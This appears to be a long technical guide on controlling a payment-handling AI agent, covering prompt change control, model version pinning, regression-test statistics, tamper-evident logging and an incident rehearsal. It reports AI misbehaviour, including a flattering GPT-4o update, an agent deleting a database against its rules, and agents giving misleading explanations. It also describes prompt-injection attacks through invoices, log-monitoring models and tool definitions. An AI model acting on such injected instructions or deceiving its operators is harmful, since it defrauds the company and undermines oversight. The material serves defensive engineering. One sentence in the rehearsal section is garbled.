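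In July 2025 an outsider bypassed review at Amazon. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build configuration contained a GitHub token with too broad a scope, which the attacker used to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. AWS's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* describes the code as instructions to wipe data, and Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* adds that it was designed to call Amazon's own coding assistant.

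A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. It revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. AWS had lacked a narrow credential and an effective review between the attacker's change and the release. A signature would not have helped, because a build service that accepts whatever is in the repository will also sign a malicious prompt. The pump maker should therefore make the repository reject any unapproved change, including one made with a build token.

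### Tests that are too narrow

A change can pass every step and still do harm if the tests miss the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes, including one to the system prompt. A new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much, so Anthropic added a line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

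Anthropic released the line on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The other two changes show why a release should include software and settings. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, and on 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of tests. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline and were hard to trace. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's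 prompt. It has also promised a longer trial period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality.

The pump maker's tests should cover deposits, credit notes, part deliveries and duplicate invoices, and should run after a change to any part of the release. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends this and suggests using records of a run to check that the agent took the right action. For invoices, this means checking whether the agent queued a payment and for how much, because the agent can write a good explanation for a wrong payment.

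Each real incident should become a new test. *Chronicle* (2026) lets a developer replay a recorded run with some components changed and the rest supplied from the record. In a trial with six recorded failures, its tests detected every original fault and accepted the fixes. To test a new prompt this way, the company has to run the model live and take the tool results from the record. The new prompt may lead the agent to make a tool call that has no recorded result, so the company also needs a simulated mailbox and ledger.

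Software can check the prompt text for contradictions and outdated references. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of their 407 prompts called for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 included instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Such pairs may be harmless if they apply to different situations, so a person has to check them. Dates, web addresses and version names become outdated, and one 34,900-word prompt contained 922 of them, although many were repeats.

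### The prompt that is actually running

The approved prompt protects the company only if the agent uses it. In February 2026, CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to break into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 22 of Lilli's API endpoints required no login and that one of them was vulnerable to SQL injection. McKinsey's programmers had used parameters for the values in the database command but had pasted the field names directly into it.

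Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and the flaw gave CodeWall write access. CodeWall found 95 AI configurations and says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one database command, without deploying any code, but it does not say that anyone did. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the firm fixed the flaw within hours and found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data.

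McKinsey's main failure was storing the prompts where anybody who could write to the database could change them without review. Lilli could have rejected an altered prompt if it had checked the prompt against a signed hash. Software that reads its prompt from a database for every request should run this check every time, since a check at start-up would miss later edits.

A second Grok incident shows that the check must cover the complete prompt. On 7 July 2025, a code change elsewhere in xAI's systems unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI traced the problem to three lines through experiments that included removing instructions. One line told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and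 Grok ended up repeating users' hate speech.

Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and could not find one of the three lines. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so people could review it without seeing what Grok was using. A fingerprint of the main prompt file could have matched even with the outdated lines in use, because they came from elsewhere. The pump maker's software should therefore check the fully assembled system prompt just before sending it to the model. This check can exclude values that change legitimately, such as today's date, if the software checks their format separately.

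### Rolling out and rolling back

Before release 15 handles live invoices, the pump maker can run it on last month's invoices with the payment tool disconnected. The software lists every invoice that releases 14 and 15 handle differently. Even without understanding prompts, the head of accounts payable can see from the list that the new release would pay the €5,200 Harlow Seals invoice. Running release 14 twice shows how many of the differences come from the model's normal variation.

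Live invoices can then move to the new release in stages. Some agents may be halfway through a job when an update arrives. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled this with its Research system, which can work on a question for a long time. Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and gradually shifted traffic to the new one. The pump maker can similarly let release 14 finish the invoices it has started, unless the release is being replaced because of a dangerous fault.

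To roll back, the company should restore the complete earlier release rather than only the old prompt, which might refer to a tool whose name or format has since changed. Permissions are an exception, because a rollback must not restore access that someone has revoked for security reasons. Notes that the agent saved under the faulty release can also cause the problem to continue, so staff should restore the earlier copy of its memory or review the new entries. A rollback does not recover the €400, but if each payment record includes the release number, staff can find and check the invoices that the agent paid under release 15.

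### Signed tool definitions

The pump maker can keep its own prompt in a repository, but an outside tool server supplies its own tool definitions. The server's owner could win approval for a harmless tool and change it later, which security researchers call a rug pull. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol to detect this. It works as follows:

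1. The tool's provider writes a definition containing its name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions, and signs it.
2. The agent's software verifies the signature with the provider's public key. This also exposes an impostor that copies a trusted tool's name and description.
3. When someone approves the tool, the software stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
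4. The software later compares the current definition with the stored one. It requests approval again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number.

The definition can also include a hash of the tool's API specification, so changing the interface requires a new version. But a provider can change what the server does without changing either document. For example, a currency converter could start keeping copies of invoices, and its signed definition would still match. Zhou and Zhang also point out that such definitions only declare permissions, and other services have to enforce them.

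Bhatt and colleagues offer demonstration code but no measurements of how well ETDI works or how much delay it adds. ETDI also depends on many tool providers adopting it and protecting their signing keys. In the meantime, the pump maker can store a hash of each approved definition itself and disable any tool whose definition changes. This ensures that a new description goes through review before it reaches the model, though it doesn't prove who wrote the definition.

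### Prompts that a vendor controls

A company that buys a finished agent may not control its system prompt. Claude Code's customers, for instance, received the length limit without changing anything. Public information about system prompts is also limited. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI published its prompts and Anthropic published those for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the prompts for their leading systems.

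Published prompts can also be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's official prompts for five Claude models with leaked versions, which were on average 6.6 times as long and contained far more about tools. The leaks may be inaccurate, but a buyer should not assume that a public prompt is the whole prompt. The pump maker can ask its vendor for advance notice of changes and the option to delay them. If the vendor refuses, the company can run its own invoice tests daily to detect changes in behaviour.

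### A prompt states a rule but does not enforce it

Even a reviewed, signed and tested prompt only influences the model, which may not follow it. The PocketOS agent deleted a database despite written rules against destructive actions. In the study by Patsakis and colleagues, many prompts leaked even though they included instructions to keep them secret.

When reviewing a new line, the pump maker should therefore ask what happens if the model ignores it. A line about the tone of emails to suppliers can go in the prompt, but if ignoring a rule could cost money, software outside the model has to enforce it. For overcharges, the payment service can compare the full invoice total, before deposits, with the purchase order. It would then hold the €5,200 invoice regardless of the prompt's wording, provided the model had read the total correctly.

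The prompt should still state the rule so that the agent doesn't keep requesting payments that the service will refuse. The prompt's statement of the rule and the service's check should be in the same release, so that the company can change and test them together if it later decides to allow overcharges of up to 2%.

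## Pinning model versions and testing replacements

The pump maker controls its own prompt, tools and permissions, but an outside provider runs the model. The agent's software requests the model by name every time it sends a prompt. The provider can assign that name to a different model, change the software that runs the model, or retire the model. The agent may then start to pay different invoices although nobody at the pump maker has changed anything.

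### Names that point to a different model

A model alias, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, points to whichever model the provider currently recommends. An application can instead request a pinned version, which is one particular model, usually with a date or version number in its name. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an agent that used the alias changed models twice in four months. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in 19 months.

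Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. OpenAI's `gpt-5` is an alias, and `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is a pinned version. But Anthropic's names since Claude 4.6 have no date and still refer to fixed models. A provider may also redirect requests for a numbered version to a different one. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that it was routing all requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. The older model had been out for eight weeks, and Google's release notes contain no earlier warning. Applications that requested 3.7 received answers from 3.8, with no error.

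The pump maker's software can compare the model name in each response with the one it requested and stop if they differ. This check works only if the provider reports the name correctly. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers and found that none let an outsider verify which model had answered. Replicate, a hosting company, comes closest because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents.

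### A withdrawn update and three serving faults

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. According to OpenAI, its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it released the update. It completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day, and ChatGPT users could not choose to stay on the earlier version in the meantime.

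A pinned version would have protected customers from that update, but it does not protect them from faults in the software that runs the model. In September 2025 Anthropic described three such faults, which had overlapped during August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected under 1% of requests until a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted the choice of the next token. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the case because customers saw no change in the interface they used.

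Anthropic's tests had missed the faults, partly because the model often recovered from an isolated error. The routing fault caused repeated trouble for some customers and none for others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

Ordinary monitoring misses such changes because the provider still returns a normal response. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of a model's outputs, their similarity to earlier ones and the results of the work. It estimates that a silent change takes between a day and several weeks to detect. The pump maker could track what share of invoices the agent pays, holds and sends to a clerk, and run a small fixed set of invoices through it every night. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also argues for continuous tests, since a provider can change a model after a release has passed its tests.

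### Retirement

Providers eventually retire pinned model versions. The rules below come from OpenAI's deprecations page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and the documentation of Google Cloud, which offers Gemini models under its own schedule.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews; less if safety requires it | They fail |
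| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Advance notice, with no stated minimum | They fail, or Google routes them to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Sets a date once the next stable version is out; blocks new access a month before it | They usually fail |

Actual notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but only three months for its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days after announcing the retirement and 14 months after the date in the model's name. A company that pins a version should therefore expect to replace it about once a year, and sometimes much sooner.

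The date can also depend on where the company buys the model. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. A user's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, describes one Google page with a retirement date for that model and another with none. The pump maker should record the date for its own platform in the agent's register entry. OpenAI makes this easier by including each model's shutdown date in the data that software can request.

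When a provider retires a model, it is safer for an agent that moves money to hit an error than to have its requests routed to a newer model. An error is disruptive but obvious. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that workflows still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after that date would fail. At the pump maker, unpaid invoices would pile up until somebody noticed. If the provider reroutes the requests instead, the work continues, but on a model that the company has not tested.

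### What a better model can break

Chishti and colleagues propose that a company treat a model update like a change to any other software it depends on. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every JSON output must have a valid format, and security tests must find no violations.

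One study tested seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand in Anthropic's web interface. Code for logins and database queries stayed reliable, but structured output varied. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A program that reads the output could fail on any of these, even if a person would consider the newer model better.

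One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change at Anthropic, but with so few runs, the failure could be normal variation. The web interface doesn't let users pin a version. The trial shows that the method can find problems, but it doesn't show how often updates cause them.

An overall score can hide such losses. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, studied four changes to an agent that fixes software bugs, using 500 real issues. They sorted the issues into 52 or 60 small groups, based on how the agent had handled them before the change, and counted the groups in which it then failed more often:

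| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions on submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Some of these groups may have got worse by chance. They averaged fewer than ten issues, and one extra failure was enough to count a group as worse. Muse and colleagues had also grouped together issues that had the same earlier result, and a group that the agent had solved completely could only stay the same or get worse.

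CASPER is meant to find the damaged groups with few test runs. It runs one to four issues from each group on the new version, then ranks the groups by changes in the failure rate and in how the agent worked. Testing in this order found the damaged groups significantly sooner than testing in a random order for all four changes. However, Muse and colleagues measured this on samples in which half the groups had got worse, so the advantage in ordinary use is uncertain. The pump maker can apply the idea with simpler groups, such as deposits, credit notes and part deliveries. It would run a few invoices from each and test further wherever new failures appear.

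### Replacing the payables agent's model

Suppose the pump maker prepares a release that differs from the current one only in its model version. It can introduce the new version in stages:

1. Run a fixed set of past invoices through both versions and compare the results.
2. Test whether the new version attempts anything forbidden.
3. Send the new version a copy of each live invoice, with its payment and email tools disconnected.
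4. Let it handle 5% of live invoices, with a low payment limit.
5. Raise the share to 25%, 50% and then 100%, checking the payments before each increase.
6. Return to the old release if the results get worse at any stage.

For the fixed set, *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed:

```
D = probability that old outcome ≠ new outcome
```

Here an outcome is a category such as "pay", "hold" or "ask a clerk". If 30 of 1,000 invoices change category, D is 3%, and a clerk can look at those 30. Some of the changes will be improvements. D misses cases where both versions pay but in different amounts, so the software should compare amounts and accounts as well. *RADE* also recommends adding fresh cases for every update. The company should keep all of these cases in its own repository. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation tool,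 so customers who kept their tests there have to move them.

The forbidden-action tests should include inputs that could lead the agent to break its limits. One invoice could contain a hidden change of bank account, and another could include instructions to split €12,000 into two payments to avoid the €10,000 cap. The test software records every tool call the model requests. An attempt counts as a failure even if the payment service would have refused it, because the test evaluates the model. A failure should normally block the release. But if the old version fails the same test equally often, blocking the new one doesn't make the company safer.

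A company can test the new version on a copy of live traffic, so that it processes today's invoices without paying them. The comparison becomes less reliable once the two versions make different tool calls, because the new version then has to work with simulated results. If the replacement comes from another provider, the company must first check that it may send suppliers' data to that provider.

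A 5% share of 90 invoices a day is four or five. The new version would need 67 working days to handle 300 invoices, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum notice. This stage can reveal a broken connection or an obvious misunderstanding, but the earlier tests have to detect small increases in the error rate.

A new model sometimes needs a different prompt. If the company changes both together and the results get worse, it can't tell which change was responsible, so it should also test the new model with the old prompt. The company can roll back to the old model only until the provider retires it. After that, it needs another tested model or clerks who can process the invoices.

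### How many test runs are enough

Suppose the new version makes no forbidden call in 300 runs. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
p ≈ 0.01
```

The pump maker can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. It handles 5,400 invoices a quarter, so a rate just under that limit could still mean about 54 failures a quarter. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

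Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both error rates are uncertain. Suppose the old version mishandles 2% of invoices and the company wants to know if the new one mishandles 4%. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004
  ≈ 1,140
```

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of detecting the increase if it is real. Smaller increases need many more runs:

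| Error rate rises from 2% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 |
| 4% | 1,140 |
| 6% | 370 |
| 10% | 130 |

Running the same invoices through both versions can reduce the number needed, because many invoices are easy or hard for both. For example, suppose only the new version fails on 2.5% of invoices, and only the old version fails on 0.5%. The error rate still rises by two percentage points, but about 590 invoices are enough to detect the increase with the same power.

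Testing many groups separately creates false alarms. If the company tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The company should test a suspicious group again on new invoices before rejecting the release.

Customers also have less control over random variation than they used to. Many reduced it by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but Anthropic has removed that parameter from the latest version of its interface, and Google has deprecated it. The pump maker should run each important test several times, but it would learn much less about other invoices from running one invoice 20 times than from running 20 different ones.

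### Why tests may not resemble live work

These calculations assume that the test invoices are a fair sample of future ones, which they rarely are. Past invoices don't include next month's new supplier or a new kind of fraud. Staff tend to choose readable test invoices with a clear correct answer. A simulated ledger responds immediately and never contains a half-finished entry. In live use, an agent's prompt may also grow much longer during a difficult case than it did in any test.

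A test set also becomes less informative as engineers use it. If they keep adjusting the prompt until every test passes, a good score may show only that the prompt suits those invoices. The company can hold back some cases and use them just once, before a release.

The runs may not be independent either. During Anthropic's routing fault, 300 tests in one long session could all have reached a healthy server. Spreading tests over several days and many separate sessions makes this less likely. Badagi and colleagues therefore treat one passing run as weak evidence and consistent scores over several weeks as much stronger evidence.

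General benchmarks resemble the pump maker's work even less. A model can lead a coding benchmark and still misread credit notes. The company can use benchmarks to choose which models to try, but it has to test those models on its own invoices to decide which one to use.

### Pinning or following the newest version

Pinning a model version gives the company time to test a replacement before using it. If the agent's behaviour changes while the version is pinned, a new model is an unlikely cause. Pinning matters more in regulated industries. Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a change in behaviour may require a new assessment, or even a notice to the regulator.

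A company that pins a model version may miss safety improvements. Anthropic's "legacy" models, for instance, no longer receive updates. A newer model may also resist prompt injection better. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 resisted it better than Opus 5, although GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5. A company that waits until its version retires also has to make a larger change under a deadline, possibly at the end of the financial year.

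The pump maker could keep one version indefinitely by running an open-weight model on its own servers. But it would have to manage the serving software itself, and some open-weight models are much easier to manipulate.

For the payables agent, the best compromise is to pin the version in live use and start testing its successor as soon as it comes out. The company can then switch when the test results justify it, without waiting for a retirement notice. An alias is reasonable for low-risk work, such as drafting internal summaries that a person reads anyway.

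### Whether a new version inherits the credentials

The company granted the agent's permissions based on tests with the old model, so it is risky to let a new version use the existing credentials, even though this would be simplest because the agent keeps its identifier in the register. Copying the permissions can also double the agent's authority while both versions are running.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, analyse this problem for agents that rewrite their own code and produce several successors. In their example, an agent that may spend 100 units has two successors. Each passes its checks and receives a copy of the original permission, so together they can spend 200. The pump maker would make the same mistake if it gave the old and new versions separate daily payment limits of €100,000 during the gradual rollout.

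Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps a central ledger of how much authority remains. It works as follows:

1. A new version has no authority while others test it. It cannot approve itself, and neither can a checker that it controls.
2. For a full replacement, the ledger withdraws the old version's authority and activates the new version's in one indivisible step. A crash cannot leave both active.
3. If two versions must run together, the ledger divides the unspent authority between them. The pump maker could give €95,000 of the daily limit to the old model and €5,000 to the new one.
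4. A rollback counts as another new version. It restores the old software but not money already spent or permissions that the company has revoked.

The protocol made the expected decision in all 32 test cases in each of two implementations. It also withstood simulated crashes and competing requests. Zhu and Wang connected it to two existing self-modifying agents, but tried only one modified or descendant version of each. These tests support the protocol's logic but don't show how well it would work in a large company. The protocol controls only actions that pass through its enforcement points.

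Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a stricter rule for financial institutions. When an agent's model version changes, the institution suspends the agent immediately, discards the old record of its normal behaviour and retests the agent. Nobody may waive the rule for agents in the two highest risk tiers. They simulated 17 agents with artificial data but did not simulate a version change, so there is no evidence yet of how often the rule would interrupt work or what it would prevent.

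Suspension makes sense when the model changes unexpectedly, as when a provider reroutes a pinned name to a different model. The pump maker can withdraw the agent's permission to queue payments and still let it read invoices and prepare drafts for a clerk. A planned replacement doesn't require suspension because the old version can keep working while the company tests the new one.

The pump maker can therefore keep one identifier but issue separate credentials for each release. The new release receives no live credentials until it passes its tests, and then starts with a low limit that counts towards the shared daily total. When the rollout is complete, the company revokes the old release's credentials, so a rollback requires a new credential, which the token service should be able to issue within minutes. These credentials identify the release the company approved, but they can't prove which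 model the provider is running, so the nightly tests have to continue.

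## Recording agent actions and testing the controls

When a payment goes wrong, the pump maker has to find out which agent queued it, which release the agent was running and where the wrong information came from. It can do this only if its software recorded those facts at the time. The company should also rehearse an attack and time the response, to find out whether its controls work before a real attacker tries them.

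### What to record for each tool call

The record of one payment to Harlow Seals might look like this:

```
call:           58213, queue payment
time:           requested 09:14:07, completed 09:14:08
agent:          payables-agent-1, copy 7
acting for:     Maria
token ID:       8c41-07
release:        14, manifest hash 5d0e92...
model:          version requested; version reported by provider
amount:         €4,800, from email 20931, matches order 4471
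bank account:   ending 3306, from the supplier's record
decision:       allowed under payment rule 12
effect:         payment 77120 queued
```

The record contains the token's ID but never the token itself, because a thief could use it. The manifest hash identifies the exact prompt, tool definitions and permissions in the release. The two model versions should match, and a difference suggests the provider has rerouted the request.

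The enforcement point and the payment service should write the record, because a manipulated agent could falsify its own. They record the request and the decision before the payment, and the effect afterwards. If the effect is missing from a record, staff should check whether the payment went through. Refused calls should also be recorded, since a series of refusals may mean that an attacker is refining the text used to manipulate the agent.

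The origin of each value is the hardest part to record. A system like CaMeL or FIDES already labels values with their sources, so it can copy the labels into the log. With an ordinary agent, the software can list only the texts the model had read before it made the call, so an investigator has to work out which of them contained the wrong account number.

Work that passes through several agents is also hard to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment error that results from a chain of decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent has its own log, and nobody can tell which agent caused the error. The Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. At the pump maker, every record for an invoice could carry the same task number.

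An investigator may also want the full text that the model read, but saving a complete copy for every request takes a lot of space. Suppose a run starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. Saving the complete prompt for each of 50 model requests takes 2.7 million tokens. Since each prompt contains the previous one, the software can instead save the first prompt and then only the additions, which takes about 103,000 tokens.

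### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone who steals money through the agent will probably want to delete the evidence. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log records.

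A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes but makes them detectable. The usual method links the records with a hash function H:

```
h₁ = H(record 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, record 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, record 3)
```

If somebody alters record 2, h₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. But an intruder who controls the log server can recalculate all of them. Every minute, the server should therefore send the latest hash to a separate system, ideally one run by another department or an outside auditor. The intruder can then alter only the last minute's records without detection.

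An auditor may need to verify one record without seeing the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To check one record among a million, the auditor needs only about 20 other hashes.

None of this shows that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every payment. The pump maker should therefore check every day that each payment on its bank statement has a record in the log, and that each completed payment in the log appears on the statement.

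Companies have to add such a log themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* found that LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules provide no complete, tamper-evident audit log by default. The design of the paper's broker includes one, but none of the 11 attacks on the broker involved an attempt to alter the log.

### Who may read the log and how long to keep it

The log contains suppliers' prices and bank details, and it shows what Maria asked the agent and when. Most staff don't need any of this. The head of accounts payable can see payment records, and engineers can see technical fields with the names and account numbers hidden. Investigators can open the full text, and the system records each time they do.

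If the company uses a model to search the log, outside text can reach that model through the log. A malicious invoice could contain a second instruction for whichever model investigates it. Three US agencies published ten practices for incidents involving AI agents on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include treating monitored output as possibly containing attacks on the monitor.

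Security teams want to keep logs for a long time because they may not discover an incident until months later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives two recent examples. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have investigated either incident.

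However, privacy law often bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. National Law Review advises that, before an incident, companies reconcile the October practices with their retention schedules, privacy duties and legal holds, which are orders to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

The pump maker could keep the short payment records as long as its other accounting records and delete the full prompts and emails after six months, unless an investigation needs them. A person can approve this schedule once instead of approving each routine deletion.

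Deleting a record would normally break the chain of hashes, so the company can store the personal data separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. Bank account numbers are easy to guess and check against a hash, so the software should add a long random value before hashing. When the retention period ends, the software deletes both the data and the random value. The remaining hash keeps the chain intact but cannot be used to recover the account number.

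### Why the model's explanation is not a record

When asked why the agent made a bad payment, the model will usually generate a plausible answer, as it did for PocketOS. It generates this answer afterwards from whatever is in its prompt, without a log of the calculations that produced the tool call. If the software has shortened a long conversation, the prompt may no longer include the invoice.

An attacker can also influence the explanation. The false invoice could include an instruction to say that the head of accounts payable confirmed the new account by phone. Maria might believe this, but the log would contain no record of approval.

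TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not evidence. The claim can still help investigators decide where to look. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour, which requires a separate record of the behaviour. Under the October practices, people verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's model family cross-check them.

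### A rehearsal: false bank details at 09:00

In this rehearsal, an email that appears to come from Harlow Seals arrives at 09:00 with an invoice and a new bank account. Two days earlier, an engineer shortened the agent's system prompt and accidentally dropped the instruction to hold any invoice that mentions a change of bank. Harlow Seals has eight other invoices due, each for €4,800. The agent queues one every 15 minutes from 09:05, and the payment run goes to the bank at noon. The times, payments and amounts are invented.

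In the first configuration, the agent shares an API key with three other programs, including payroll. The key allows changes to bank accounts. The software passes emails to the model without labelling them, and anyone can edit the prompt on an admin page that keeps no edit history.

In the second configuration, the agent has its own identity and short-lived tokens. The software labels outside text, and no value from an email can change a bank account. Each release is signed and recorded.

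| Time | Shared key, unlabelled text, unrecorded prompt | All three controls |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The email arrives | The email arrives and the software labels it |
| 09:01 | The agent changes the supplier's bank account | The agent requests the change; the enforcement point refuses it and alerts Maria |
| 09:04 | Nobody has noticed | Maria opens the alert, which identifies the agent, its release and the email |
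| 09:05 | The agent queues the first payment to the thief | The agent queues a payment to the correct account |
| 09:07 | | Maria has disabled the agent, and every gateway refuses its calls |
| 09:20 | The agent queues the second payment to the thief | An engineer compares the last two releases and finds the missing sentence |
| 09:30 | | The previous release is running with new credentials |
| 09:40 | Maria happens to notice the foreign bank account | |
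| 10:10 | An engineer has checked all four programs and traced the change to the agent | |
| 10:15 | The engineer shuts the agent down on one server, but an unlisted copy keeps running on another | |
| 10:40 | The company cancels the shared key, which also stops the other three programs | |
| 12:00 | The bank run leaves without the seven false payments, which Maria has removed | The bank run leaves as usual |
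| 15:00 | An engineer has pieced together an earlier prompt from old chat messages | |

The payment service checks accounts in both configurations. The check fails in the first because it compares each payment with the supplier's record, which the agent has just changed.

| Measure (all figures invented) | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Payments queued to the thief | 7, worth €33,600 | 0 |
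| From the email's arrival to noticing | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| From noticing to identifying the agent | 30 minutes | Immediate |
| From noticing to stopping the agent | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Other programs stopped | 3 | 0 |
| From noticing to restoring the last good release | 320 minutes, without proof that it is the right one | 26 minutes |

The seven payments count as money at risk rather than money lost, because Maria noticed the account before noon and could remove them. If she had noticed it at 12:30, all eight payments would have gone out.

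The comparison is slightly unfair because the second configuration blocks the attack at the start. The company should repeat the rehearsal with that protection switched off, so that the agent can change the account, and have Maria notice at 09:22 in both configurations. Stopping the agent still takes an hour with the shared key, and it queues six payments worth €28,800, whereas with a separate identity stopping it takes three minutes and it queues two payments worth €9,600. The difference in this run comes entirely from the time taken to identify and stop the agent, the terms of the exposure sum that earlier detection cannot reduce.

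A real rehearsal should use a fictitious supplier and a bank account the company owns. The clerks should know that a test will happen that month, but not which day. The end of the month is a good time because 20 copies of the agent are running and everyone is busy.

Preparation matters as much as the exercise. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list each system's non-human identities, map its data flows and document how it fails. They should also draw up a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. The pump maker's tree should cover whether to cancel a key that payroll also uses, a decision that took half an hour in the first configuration.

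### Acceptance tests

A rehearsal tests people and systems together, while acceptance tests check one control at a time. The company can run acceptance tests before an agent first goes live. The time limits below are examples, and each company should adjust them to the damage its agent could do in that time.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Disable one agent during work | Every gateway refuses its calls within 60 seconds, and the other agents complete their next calls |
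| Present a copied token from another machine | The service refuses it, and an alert reaches a person within five minutes |
| Send 60 invoices with false bank details | No account changes, no payment goes to a false account, and the log records each attempt |
| Change one character in the live prompt | The software does not send the prompt to the model |
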